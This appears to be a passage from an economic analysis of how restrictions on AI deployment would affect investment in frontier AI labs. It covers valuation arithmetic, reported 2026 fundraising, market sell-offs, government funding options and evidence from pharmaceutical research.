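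$$V = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{E(\Pi_t)}{(1+r)^t}$$

today. Investors will pay for a research program that costs $C$ if $V > C$.

Suppose a program should earn $10 billion a year forever and $r$ is 10%. Then $V$ is $100 billion. A legislature starts to consider a rule that would remove 20% of the profit, and investors give it a 50% chance of passing. Expected profit falls to

$$0.5 \times \$10\text{ billion} + 0.5 \times \$8\text{ billion} = \$9\text{ billion}$$

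a year, so $V$ drops by 10%, to $90 billion, before anyone votes. If the rule passes, $V$ falls further to $80 billion. If it fails, $V$ goes back to $100 billion.

The effect on the research budget depends on the program's cost. Investors would fund all of a $70 billion program even after the rule passed, but the possibility of the rule would be enough to stop them from funding a $95 billion one. A 10% fall in expected profit can therefore reduce spending by much more or much less than 10%, depending on how many of a lab's plans were barely worth funding.

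A lab can also accept worse terms. If it is worth $1 trillion after selling $100 billion of new shares, the buyers own 10% of it. If a rule lowers that value to $800 billion, the buyers get 12.5% for the same $100 billion. The existing owners may dislike giving up a larger share, but the researchers still get the same funding.

### Why some rules would worry investors more

In the example above, a rule that takes 20% of the profit lowers $V$ by less than 2% if it lasts one year, by 12% if it lasts ten, and by 20% if it is permanent. The effect on funding therefore depends on how long investors expect the rule to last, and even a strict law may reduce funding only slightly if they expect the next legislature to repeal it.

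Investors can also avoid a rule that covers only one lab. If that lab's customers move to a rival, new investment can follow them, and someone who already owns shares in both labs loses little. To avoid an industry-wide rule, investors would have to put their money into something other than AI.

Narrow rules have less effect on investors who hope for very large later returns. Suppose investors value a lab at $1.5 trillion, with $500 billion coming from its current kind of business and $1 trillion from a one-in-ten chance that it will build AI worth $10 trillion. A 50% chance of losing 20% of the current business would then lower the lab's value by $50 billion, or about 3%. A rule as narrow as an Illinois ban on AI therapy would hardly matter to these investors.

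Private investors would care a great deal about a permanent limit on AI agents, because it might stop the lab from ever selling the AI they hope for. A 50% chance of a rule that halved the $10 trillion prize would lower the lab's value by $250 billion, or 17%. The loss would be smaller if the lab could profit from such AI without selling access to it, for example by using it to design drugs.

### What Anthropic raised in 2026

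Anthropic raised $65 billion in a funding round in May and later raised more by selling shares to the public. On November 17, it was offering about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. According to Anthropic (2026), it ended up selling 1.1 billion at $83 each, for $91.6 billion before fees. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price.

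Anthropic's offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and was the largest ever, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). SpaceX had set the previous record only five months earlier, when it raised $85.7 billion in June.

Anthropic raised about $228 billion in 2026, including $110.8 billion in the first half of the year. Its revenue in the first nine months was $33 billion. By then, customers were paying for nearly all of its research, so most of the new money went into reserve.

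That reserve would protect Anthropic from even a severe restriction for years. The share sales brought the money available to it to about $264 billion. If new rules had frozen its revenue at $68 billion a year from October 2026, that would keep it going past the end of 2030. Without the share sales, it would have run out during 2029. If it had sold nothing at all from October, the $264 billion would still have lasted until about the beginning of 2029. (These estimates leave out payments under arrangements with no fixed price.)

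Investors provided this money because they expected sales to grow, and they might have refused if they had seen a broad restriction coming. A law passed in 2027 would make it harder for Anthropic to sell more shares, but the company would keep the money it has already raised.

The seven companies that bought shares privately have an extra reason to invest, because they all sell chips, memory or computing power for AI. Suppose a chipmaker keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If it invests $1 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on the company's chips, the chipmaker gets $600 million back, so its stake costs $400 million. It might therefore fund a restricted lab that other investors had given up on. But the chipmaker's money comes from AI spending, so a restriction that hurt every lab would leave it with less to invest.

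### Labs with nothing to sell

Some investors fund AI research at companies with no sales. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 with the single goal of building safe AI that far surpasses people. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI had no product or revenue and was valued at $32 billion when Nvidia made a "substantial" investment in July 2026. SSI expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

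News reports put Nvidia's investment in SSI at $5 billion, on top of the $7 billion SSI had already raised, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026). Nvidia had made a similar deal in March with Thinking Machines Lab, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab did not release its first model until July.

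A sales ban would have cost Safe Superintelligence nothing in those two years. But its backers presumably expect to profit eventually, and the company might have been close to unveiling a product by late August, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). A permanent ban could therefore still deter them.

The sums are also small by frontier standards. Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised $12 billion in total, which OpenAI would spend in less than two months. A famous scientist can evidently raise money for a small lab before it has customers, but investors have yet to fund a lab of OpenAI's size that had none.

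### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, partly because investors expected new limits on the industry, though the fall began for other reasons. Interest rates had risen in late summer, making it harder for indebted companies to raise money. On October 29, Alphabet lost 13% of its value, its worst day ever, after reporting slower growth in search advertising. Google's own AI answers were part of the cause, according to *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026). Amazon then reported a steep drop in free cash flow. Intel's shares fell 29% the next day, after it forecast a long slowdown in sales of personal computers.

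Investors also doubted that the industry's spending, then close to $1 trillion, would pay off, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). None of this had much to do with regulation.

The US midterm elections on November 3 added a political reason for the selloff in tech stocks. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* that voters backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit AI data center construction. Two days later, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell more than 5% during the day, though the losses were very uneven.

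| Company | Main business | Fall during November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | Renting out AI computing power | 15% |
| AMD | Chips | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI computing power | 12% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| Meta | Advertising | 3.4% |
| Amazon | Online retail and cloud computing | 2.5% |
| Alphabet | Advertising and cloud computing | 2% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | 2% |

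The figure for Meta comes from Oreskovic and the others from Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

Politics can explain at most about half of the index's decline. On November 5 the Nasdaq was about 10% below its October 6 record, and roughly half of that drop came that day. Some of the day's drop may also have come from investors' continuing worries about financing and returns.

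The voters had also objected to data centers, not to AI products. If developers build fewer data centers, chipmakers lose orders, but the labs can still sell all the AI that their existing chips can run. They may be able to charge more for it while computing power is scarce. The sell-off is therefore weak evidence of how investors would react to limits on deployment.

Investors respond to rules before anyone passes them. Reuters reports that UBS analysts estimated construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, now expected growth in the big companies' capital expenditure to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029, though he still thought they would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

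Anthropic went public two weeks after the worst day of the AI sell-off. Its shares rose 17% on the first day of trading (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*). The next day they fell 8.5% as the sell-off continued (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*).

Anthropic's shares had dropped below $76 by November 24, with no clear cause, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) puts their December 4 close at $91.88. When the price swings this much, a new rule would have to be very damaging for its effect to stand out.

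A low share price makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise new money, though it doesn't take away what the company has already raised. To raise $10 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 132 million shares at $76 each, compared with about 120 million at $83. Inquisitr says a long slump could also hurt private startups.

Rapley (2026) argued in *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* that investors still had faith in AI's long-term potential but wanted something concrete before they paid more. Growing sales are the best evidence a lab can offer them, and a restriction would remove some of that evidence along with the revenue. OpenAI needs about $10 billion of outside money or savings every quarter, so it would be badly placed to wait for investors' mood to improve.

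### Borrowed money

Lenders would probably pull back before shareholders did, because a lender gets no more than the agreed interest however well the borrower does. Suppose a lender offers $100 at 10% interest and expects a 95% chance of full repayment and a 5% chance of getting nothing. Its expected return is $104.50. If a new rule lowers the chance of repayment to 85%, that falls to $93.50, less than it lent. It would have to charge about 23% interest to bring the expected return back to $104.50. A shareholder who hopes to make ten times her money can tolerate the extra risk much more easily.

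Debt matters most for the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius that borrow heavily to build data centers and rent out the computing power. Their shares fell by at least half between October 6 and November 5. Reuters reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default over five years reached a record. Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data center projects run by Nebius and two other companies.

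If neoclouds can't borrow, they will build fewer data centers, and labs that planned to rent that capacity will have less compute or pay more for it. A restriction could therefore slow research even at a lab with plenty of money. The richest companies could avoid this by paying for the data centers themselves.

### How shares have reacted to AI rules

In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Kris Shen (2025) used an event study, which compares share prices before and after an announcement, to measure the effect of President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023. Shen sorted listed American companies into five groups by how often managers and analysts used AI terms on earnings calls. Over the ten trading days after the order, shares in the group that used these terms most did 1.84% worse than shares in the group that used them least, after adjusting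 for the overall market. After the launch of ChatGPT, they had done 1.49% better.

The gap between the groups was small and statistically insignificant after Trump won the 2016 election and after Biden won in 2020. The gap after the AI order was smaller when Shen left out the largest fifth of companies, which suggests that investors expected AI rules to fall mainly on big, established firms.

The order mostly called for reports and guidelines and did not limit sales, so an actual restriction might have a larger effect. The result comes from a single event, and many other things could have moved AI shares in those ten days. The measurement starts the day after the order, so it leaves out the first day's reaction. OpenAI and Anthropic were private and are not in the sample.

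Rules can even help the companies best prepared for them. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, finds that companies that had a large European presence and were quickly hiring AI staff earned higher returns when the EU announced its first proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. Experience with European rules apparently helps a company comply with new ones, and weaker competitors may struggle. A large lab with a big legal department could gain from safety rules in the same way.

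Uncertainty about policy can reduce funding, apart from the effect of any rule, by raising the return $r$ that investors demand. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Yanhui Shen, 2026) measured how shares responded to news about four kinds of AI risk, using 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025. Only the kind labelled misinformation had a reliable effect on returns, and the peaks in that category came mainly from news about AI policy, such as the EU's AI Act and American executive orders.

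The shares that gained most from such news earned roughly half a percentage point a month more than those that gained least. Shen's explanation is that the news made policy clearer, and that investors want higher returns for holding shares that suffer when policy is unclear. The companies most affected also tended to invest heavily, as AI companies do. The explanation depends on Shen's reading of the articles behind the peaks, so the link to regulation is plausible but far from certain.

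A small rise in $r$ can lower $V$ as much as a rule can. For the program that earns $10 billion a year, raising $r$ from 10% to 11% lowers $V$ from $100 billion to $91 billion, almost the same loss as from a 50% chance of a rule that takes a fifth of the profit. But a clear and final law removes some of the uncertainty, which would lower $r$ and offset part of the lost profit. Years of argument over a strict law might therefore reduce funding more than a mild law would.

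The cleanest recent test came on September 14, 2026, when technology shares fell after AI company executives called for slower development, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*. The Nasdaq lost 0.6%, while Nvidia lost 3.4% and the memory maker Micron 5.3%.

If a slowdown would halve Nvidia's future profits (a guess), a 3.4% fall in its share price means investors thought a slowdown had become about seven percentage points more likely. They either doubted that the industry would slow down or expected a slowdown to leave most of the profits intact. Share prices fell most among the companies that supply AI data centers, which would lose orders if labs trained less.

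### Who would be left after a squeeze

In a funding squeeze, neoclouds would probably run into trouble first, followed by new labs without products and by OpenAI, unless it had raised a large reserve in time. Anthropic could last for years on its savings, and Alphabet and Meta could continue for as long as their advertising revenue held up. A crash like the one Ellen hopes for would therefore do the least harm to companies already among the largest in AI.

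The most capable lab sets the frontier, so total research spending can fall without slowing frontier progress. For example, a conglomerate and an independent lab might each have 40 units of R&D compute. If the independent lab runs out of money and sells half its chips to the conglomerate, the conglomerate then has 60 units. The total is still 80, but the largest research program has grown by half. The conglomerate might also hire the other lab's best researchers.

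Less competition could instead lead Google to spend less on AI. It spends heavily partly to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. If both had to cut back, Google could release models less often and still lead, and shareholders might ask it to save the money. Shareholders do watch this spending, as the 13% fall in Alphabet's share price in October showed. Whether frontier progress slowed would then depend on how much Google's managers wanted more capable AI for its own sake, and on whether Meta or a Chinese company was close behind.

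The independent labs might also survive by relying more on the conglomerates. Google and Microsoft already own part of Anthropic. Their latest shares carry no votes, and Anthropic's founders control just over half of the voting power on most matters, according to Anthropic's November filing. A lab with $264 billion can insist on terms like these, but one about to miss a payment to its cloud supplier could not, and might have to accept a takeover unless a government or sovereign wealth fund offered it money first.

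## Would governments pay instead?

The United States could afford to fund a frontier lab. OpenAI's adjusted costs, roughly $84 billion a year, equal about one month of American defense spending. But governments have so far spent mainly on chips, data centers and the use of AI, and very little on training frontier models. A government that restricted AI for security reasons might want to start paying for training, but one that restricted it because voters disliked it would find that awkward.

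### What a state could afford

The United States has twice paid for a very large technical project at speed. Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the project that built the atomic bomb with the program that landed astronauts on the moon. Each took about 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces in a year) in its most expensive year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, convert that share to about $122 billion in today's economy, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. OpenAI's share would be

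$$\frac{\$84\text{ billion}}{\$30{,}500\text{ billion}} \approx 0.28\%.$$

| | Billions of dollars a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 84 | 0.28% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | 142 | 0.47% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak | 122 | 0.4% |
| US defense budget | about 1,000 | 3.3% |

Paying all the bills of both independent labs would therefore cost a little more than either historical project did at its peak. But a rescue could cost much less. By the earlier estimates, a restriction that cut sales by a fifth would cost the two labs about $3.8 billion in cash each quarter, and replacing that would take about $15 billion a year, or 1.5% of the defense budget.

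The bill would grow quickly if the government wanted the labs to keep up their recent pace. If all of OpenAI's costs tripled annually, as its compute spending has, they would reach $252 billion in a year and exceed the present defense budget in a little over two years. A government that funded a lab at this year's level would prevent its collapse but leave it far behind its plans.

Other governments would find it harder to pay. China's economy is about two thirds the size of America's, so OpenAI's costs would be around 0.4% of Chinese GDP, the same share that the Manhattan Project took of American GDP. A one-party state can presumably spend that much if its leaders want to. The European Union's members could afford it together, but the EU's own budget is under €200 billion a year, and funding a single lab would take more than a third of it.

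A year of OpenAI's costs, $84 billion, is about 15% of the United Arab Emirates' annual GDP. But Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, which invest the state's oil money, manage around $1.7 trillion, so they could cover those costs with about 5% of their assets.

### What the United States has paid for

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even the full $200 million would not cover OpenAI's costs for a day. The Pentagon was buying AI tools for its own use, and any contribution to training the next model was incidental.

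The Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, is the largest civilian program. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025, and its supporters compare it to the Manhattan Project. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). In October the department awarded another $159 million to projects (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

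The Genesis Mission mostly pays scientists to use AI, so comparing it to the Manhattan Project is misleading. Its goal is to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). The AI industry is also giving the government some support, with industry partners committing $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

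Congress has given the Genesis mission little money. Wilkinson reports that both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November allows about $468 million for Genesis work, which is what OpenAI spends in two days. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, said it was "limited by funding."

The government has been more generous to chipmakers. In August 2025 it bought about 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive as grants. Intel makes chips and doesn't train frontier models, so the money supports the labs only through their suppliers, and only after years of factory building.

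### Shares that bring a lab no money

A government can take a stake in a lab without giving it any money. In June 2026, Trump said the United States might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case a few days earlier. By the following month, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares and proposed that its rivals do the same (*OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

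OpenAI would donate these shares to a fund that pays returns to citizens, and taxpayers would contribute nothing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. The plan would still give the government a financial interest in the share price. For comparison, 5% of Anthropic is worth $75 billion at its offering price. If a proposed restriction lowered that price by a tenth, a public fund holding that stake would lose $7.5 billion, and people would complain to their legislators.

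### China, the Gulf and Europe

China's government has spent most heavily on chips. In May 2024 it started the third phase of its national semiconductor fund, with 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). In January 2025 it started a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). In March 2025 officials announced a venture fund meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) from local governments and private investors over 20 years, for AI and several other technologies.

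Chinese local governments subsidize computing. In 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that companies can use to rent computing power, and several provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips. Some cities also buy shares in labs. In March 2025 investors backed by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Z.ai. That money can pay for training, but it is tiny compared with an American lab's budget. Alibaba and DeepSeek train their models mainly with private money.

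The Gulf's sovereign funds come closest to paying for frontier training, because they buy new shares in American labs, which can spend the money on anything. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and joined its Stargate data center venture in January 2025. Qatar's sovereign fund took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. Saudi Arabia's fund set up its own AI company, Humain, in May 2025, and data centers are a large part of its plan.

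Sovereign wealth funds want a return, so a restriction would discourage them much as it would private investors. But they also have other motives. A Gulf state might accept a poor return if the lab built data centers on its territory or gave it early access to new models. Such a state could rescue an American lab weakened by the restriction, unless the US government blocked the deal on security grounds.

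In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, mostly from private companies. It set aside €20 billion of this for a few very large computing centers, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, where European labs could train models. In October 2025 the Commission promised another €1 billion to help industries adopt AI.

| Program | Announced | Billions of dollars | Mainly pays for |
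|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contracts with four labs | June and July 2025 | up to 0.8 | Adoption |
| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | By July 2026 | over 5 | Adoption in science |
| US stake in Intel | August 2025 | 8.9 | Chips |
| China's semiconductor fund, third phase | May 2024 | 47 | Chips |
| China's national AI fund | January 2025 | 8 | AI companies of all kinds |
| City investments in Z.ai | March 2025 | 0.25 | A lab, including training |
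| EU computing centers | February 2025 | about 21 | Data centers |

The amounts cover different periods and some are only targets, so their total would mean little. Government money for chips and data centers helps frontier labs even if none of it goes to them directly, because it lowers the price of computing power and lets each dollar a lab has left buy more research.

### Guarantees and other cheap help

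A government can also support a lab without giving it cash. In November 2025, Sarah Friar of OpenAI said at a conference that a federal guarantee, which she called a "backstop," could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She withdrew the word the same day. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI because the country had at least five major frontier companies, and if one failed, others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. But the month before, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

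In the earlier example of a $100 loan, a 15% risk of default pushed the interest rate to about 23%. If the government promises to repay whatever the lab can't, the lender can get the same expected return at 4.5%. The lab receives its $100, and the government pays nothing unless the lab defaults. The government's expected cost is about $15, and that cost may not appear for years.

Sacks's argument applies to the failure of one company. If a restriction hurt every frontier lab at once, there might be no healthy rival to take over, and an administration worried about China would have a reason to reconsider.

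Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a rescue is already under way. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and credit guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. Their examples include a Securities and Exchange Commission exemption for some data center debt and a White House request that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. The permitting bill, which the Senate passed in November 2026, would help companies build data centers.

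"Bailout" is a strong word for this, given that Anthropic raised $117.6 billion from investors in the same month. But these tools could directly offset a restriction on deployment. If a state's liability law costs a lab $1 billion a year and Congress overrides the law, the lab gets the money back and no subsidy appears in any budget.

The same month, Trump intervened to restore Jensen Huang as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company's shares soared. Critics saw this as the first government bailout of the AI industry and a step toward a taxpayer-funded one, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026). The intervention put no money into training, but it suggests that Trump will act quickly when AI shares fall.

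### Why a rescue might come

Military rivalry is the main reason to expect governments to fund frontier training. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that officials would become frightened "somewhere around 26/27." He expected them to discover how far China had infiltrated American labs, and he expected the national security state to take a large part in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.

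Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a program like the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses who would own and fund such a project. It also asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

The forum post *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes the idea that fear of China leads to a state project. A commenter on the post defended Aschenbrenner's logic, arguing that once an adversary could gain a great deal by stealing a model, protecting it would become a national security problem and officials would have to get closely involved in the lab.

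Events in 2026 fit the first half of Aschenbrenner's forecast, that officials would get closely involved. The government ordered Anthropic to withhold two models from foreigners, and OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at its request. But officials only controlled who could use the models and left private investors to pay for them. Security concerns can therefore lead a government to control models without funding them, as long as investors are willing to pay. These events don't show whether the government would care enough to replace investors' money if a restriction drove them away.

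Security exemptions would give governments an easy way to fund the labs. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Under such an exemption, a lab could lose civilian customers and still sell to armies and intelligence agencies. To replace a 20% loss of sales, military buyers would have to spend about $8 billion more a year at OpenAI and $14 billion more at Anthropic. Together that is 2.2% of the American defense budget, but many times what the Pentagon has offered the labs so far.

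China already both restricts AI and supports it. Since August 2023, its rules have required many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before they offer generative AI to the public. Companies that develop such AI without offering it to the public are exempt. Over the same period, the state has expanded its funds for chips and AI, so a government can evidently want to control how people use AI without wanting less of it.

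### Why it might not

Whether governments would pay depends a great deal on the motive for the restriction. If voters elect legislators who promise to rein in AI, those legislators will be uncomfortable explaining why taxpayers should now fund it. Distrust of AI crosses party lines in the United States. Lichtenberg describes growing unease among Trump's supporters and says that Republican strategists were watching it in the polls.

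Democrats have begun to promise that they will refuse to bail out AI companies. Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution against such bailouts on October 28, 2026 (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The resolution (Casar, 2026) opposes emergency lending, capital infusions and debt guarantees for insolvent AI companies, and says that they should go through bankruptcy. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that refusing would help Democrats build a lasting majority.

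The resolution is not binding. It also concerns companies that are already insolvent, so it would not apply to a large defense contract with a solvent lab. A president who wanted to help a lab would have a strong reason to sign such a contract before the lab became insolvent.

Ordinary budgets are slow to pass. The American fiscal year began on October 1, and in late November Congress still had not settled funding for the Genesis Mission. A lab that triples its compute spending every year increases it by about 20% during a two-month delay. Congress can move faster in an emergency. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion rescue of the financial system within three weeks of the failure of the bank Lehman Brothers. A sudden crash in AI shares might make Congress act that fast, but a sales ban that gradually weakened the labs probably would not.

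A government that paid would still need the labs, because their staff know how to train frontier models. The labs and the cloud companies also control most of the suitable chips. Berg and Ho define a national project as one that consolidates private computing power under the government's direction. They estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute as before and bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. With $244 billion a year for three years, the project would be about two years ahead of schedule by the end of 2027.

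Private spending has since outgrown that estimate. The largest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, almost three times the annual sum Berg and Ho assumed for their project. New public money would therefore add less than they expected, but pooling computing power would still concentrate a great deal of it in one place.

For someone who wants slower progress, the risk of provoking such a project is serious even if it is small. Suppose a restriction would slow the frontier by three months, but has a 10% chance of leading the government to pool the country's compute and bring progress forward by twelve. (Both the three months and the 10% are invented.) The expected slowdown is then

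$$0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 12 = 1.5 \text{ months},$$

half of what it was. At a 20% chance it is zero.

### Secrecy and control

A state project could be far more secret than a company with customers. The Congressional Research Service recounts that during the Manhattan Project, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a blank check while they "remained completely in the dark." Outside researchers could not probe a secret model for flaws the way Amazon's researchers probed Fable 5. But military security might make the model harder for China to steal.

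State funding would also concentrate power. Today several competing companies have frontier models, and customers, courts and journalists can put pressure on each of them. A single national project would put the best model and much of the country's compute under the president. A small number of officials would decide who could use them, and against whom.

It is less clear whether such a project would be easier to stop. A legislature can end a program by cutting one line of a budget, and the government could agree with China to limit its own project without forcing private companies to comply. Spending on Apollo fell quickly after its peak in 1966, and NASA canceled the last three planned moon landings.

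The Manhattan Project shows how a military program can outlast its original purpose. American leaders started it because they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, yet the project continued, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds after learning that Germany had no serious bomb program. Funding peaked in fiscal 1946, a year that fell mostly after Japan's surrender. The Manhattan Project seems a more relevant precedent than Apollo, because a race for more capable AI lacks the clear endpoint that Apollo had.

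### Money moving between the United States and China

An American restriction would help Chinese labs most if it applied only to American sellers. Suppose it drove away customers who spend $10 billion a year with American labs. If half of that business went to Chinese labs at a fifth of the price, their revenue would rise by $1 billion a year. A ban on the use itself would bring them no extra revenue, because it would cover Chinese models too.

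Investors could also move some money to Chinese labs. Since January 2025, American rules have restricted American investment in some Chinese AI companies. Gulf funds have more freedom, but Washington can threaten their supply of Nvidia chips if they invest heavily in China. Export controls also make it hard for Chinese labs to use extra money to get the most advanced computing power. Each dollar that left an American lab would therefore add much less than a dollar's worth of research in China.

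The political response could be larger than the movement of customers or investors. If Chinese models caught up while American labs were short of money, the US government would face strong pressure to lift the restriction or fund the labs itself. China might respond to an American state project with a larger one, and both governments would then be paying for training that the restriction was meant to discourage.

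If China restricted deployment, American labs would find it harder to argue that they needed public money to stay ahead. If both countries restricted deployment together, each would have less reason to rescue its labs. But that would require the kind of agreement between governments that deployment limits were meant to make unnecessary.

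## What happened in other industries when the market was restricted?

Research usually shrank when the market did, by anywhere from a few percent to nearly all of it. Studies of the drug industry suggest that a 20% smaller market would lead to 5% to 30% less innovation. Research on genetically modified crops in Europe, supersonic airliners and American nuclear power fell much more under bans and strict rules, but foreign companies or governments kept at least part of the work going.

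### How drug research follows the market

Economists have studied the link between sales and research most closely in medicine. They measure it by the elasticity of innovation,

$$\eta = \frac{\text{percentage change in new products}}{\text{percentage change in revenue}}.$$

If $\eta$ is 0.5, a 10% fall in revenue leads to 5% fewer new drugs. $\eta$ combines the effect of lost sales on budgets with the effect of smaller budgets on results, and it accounts for any investor money that replaces the lost sales.

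It is hard to tell how much a larger market leads to new drugs, because a good new drug also creates its own sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, got around this by using changes in the American population, which drug companies can't control. They worked out how much people of each age spent on 33 categories of drugs. They calculated how each market would have changed between 1970 and 2000 if those spending habits had stayed the same while the baby boomers grew older and incomes rose.

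When this potential market grew by 1%, companies brought out 4% to 6% more drugs with a new active ingredient. Actual sales rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so the number of new drugs rose by only 1% to 1.5% for each 1% rise in actual sales. By contrast, an elasticity of 5, taken literally, would mean that a market 20% smaller got no new drugs at all. Companies also seemed to adjust their research 10 to 20 years before the market changed, and approval typically comes 10 to 15 years after the research.

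*Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2014) found a much smaller effect using worldwide sales from 1997 to 2007. To isolate changes in demand that new drugs had not caused, the researchers used deaths from each kind of disease and countries' GDP. Their preferred estimate is that a 1% larger market leads to 0.23% more new drugs, which means that the industry needs about $2.5 billion of extra revenue for each additional drug. They suggest that the effect is small because good ideas for drugs are getting harder to find and because competition lowers profit margins as more companies enter a market.

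Geography explains part of the gap between the two studies. *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues, 2025) points out that drug companies earn most of their profit in the United States, so losing a dollar of sales there matters more than losing one elsewhere. If only American sales mattered, the 0.23 estimate would become 0.58. Its literature review gives a long-run range of 0.25 to 1.5 for American revenue.

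The elasticity also rises with the size of the price cut, because a small cut stops only the projects that were barely worth funding. In a simulation by Abbott and Vernon that the review discusses, the implied elasticity is about 0.6 for price cuts of 10% to 25% and about 1.4 for cuts of 40% to 50%.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Less innovation if the AI market were 20% smaller |
|---|---|---|
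| Dubois and colleagues | 0.23 | 5% |
| Simulation of small price cuts | 0.6 | 12% |
| Simulation of large price cuts | 1.4 | 28% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, actual sales | 1 to 1.5 | 20% to 30% |

The range happens to be close to the R&D cuts calculated earlier from company accounts, 6% at OpenAI and around 30% at Anthropic. Those figures don't account for anyone replacing the lost money, while the drug estimates include any replacement that took place.

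The lower half of the range seems more plausible for a moderate restriction on AI. The population studies compare categories of drugs, and a company that expects to sell less acne cream can move its chemists to heart disease. The studies then record a loss in one category and a gain in the other, even if total research stays the same. Similarly, a ban on AI therapy might stop a lab from working on therapy without reducing its total research. The AI market is also growing far faster than any drug market in these studies, so any estimate based on drugs is rough.

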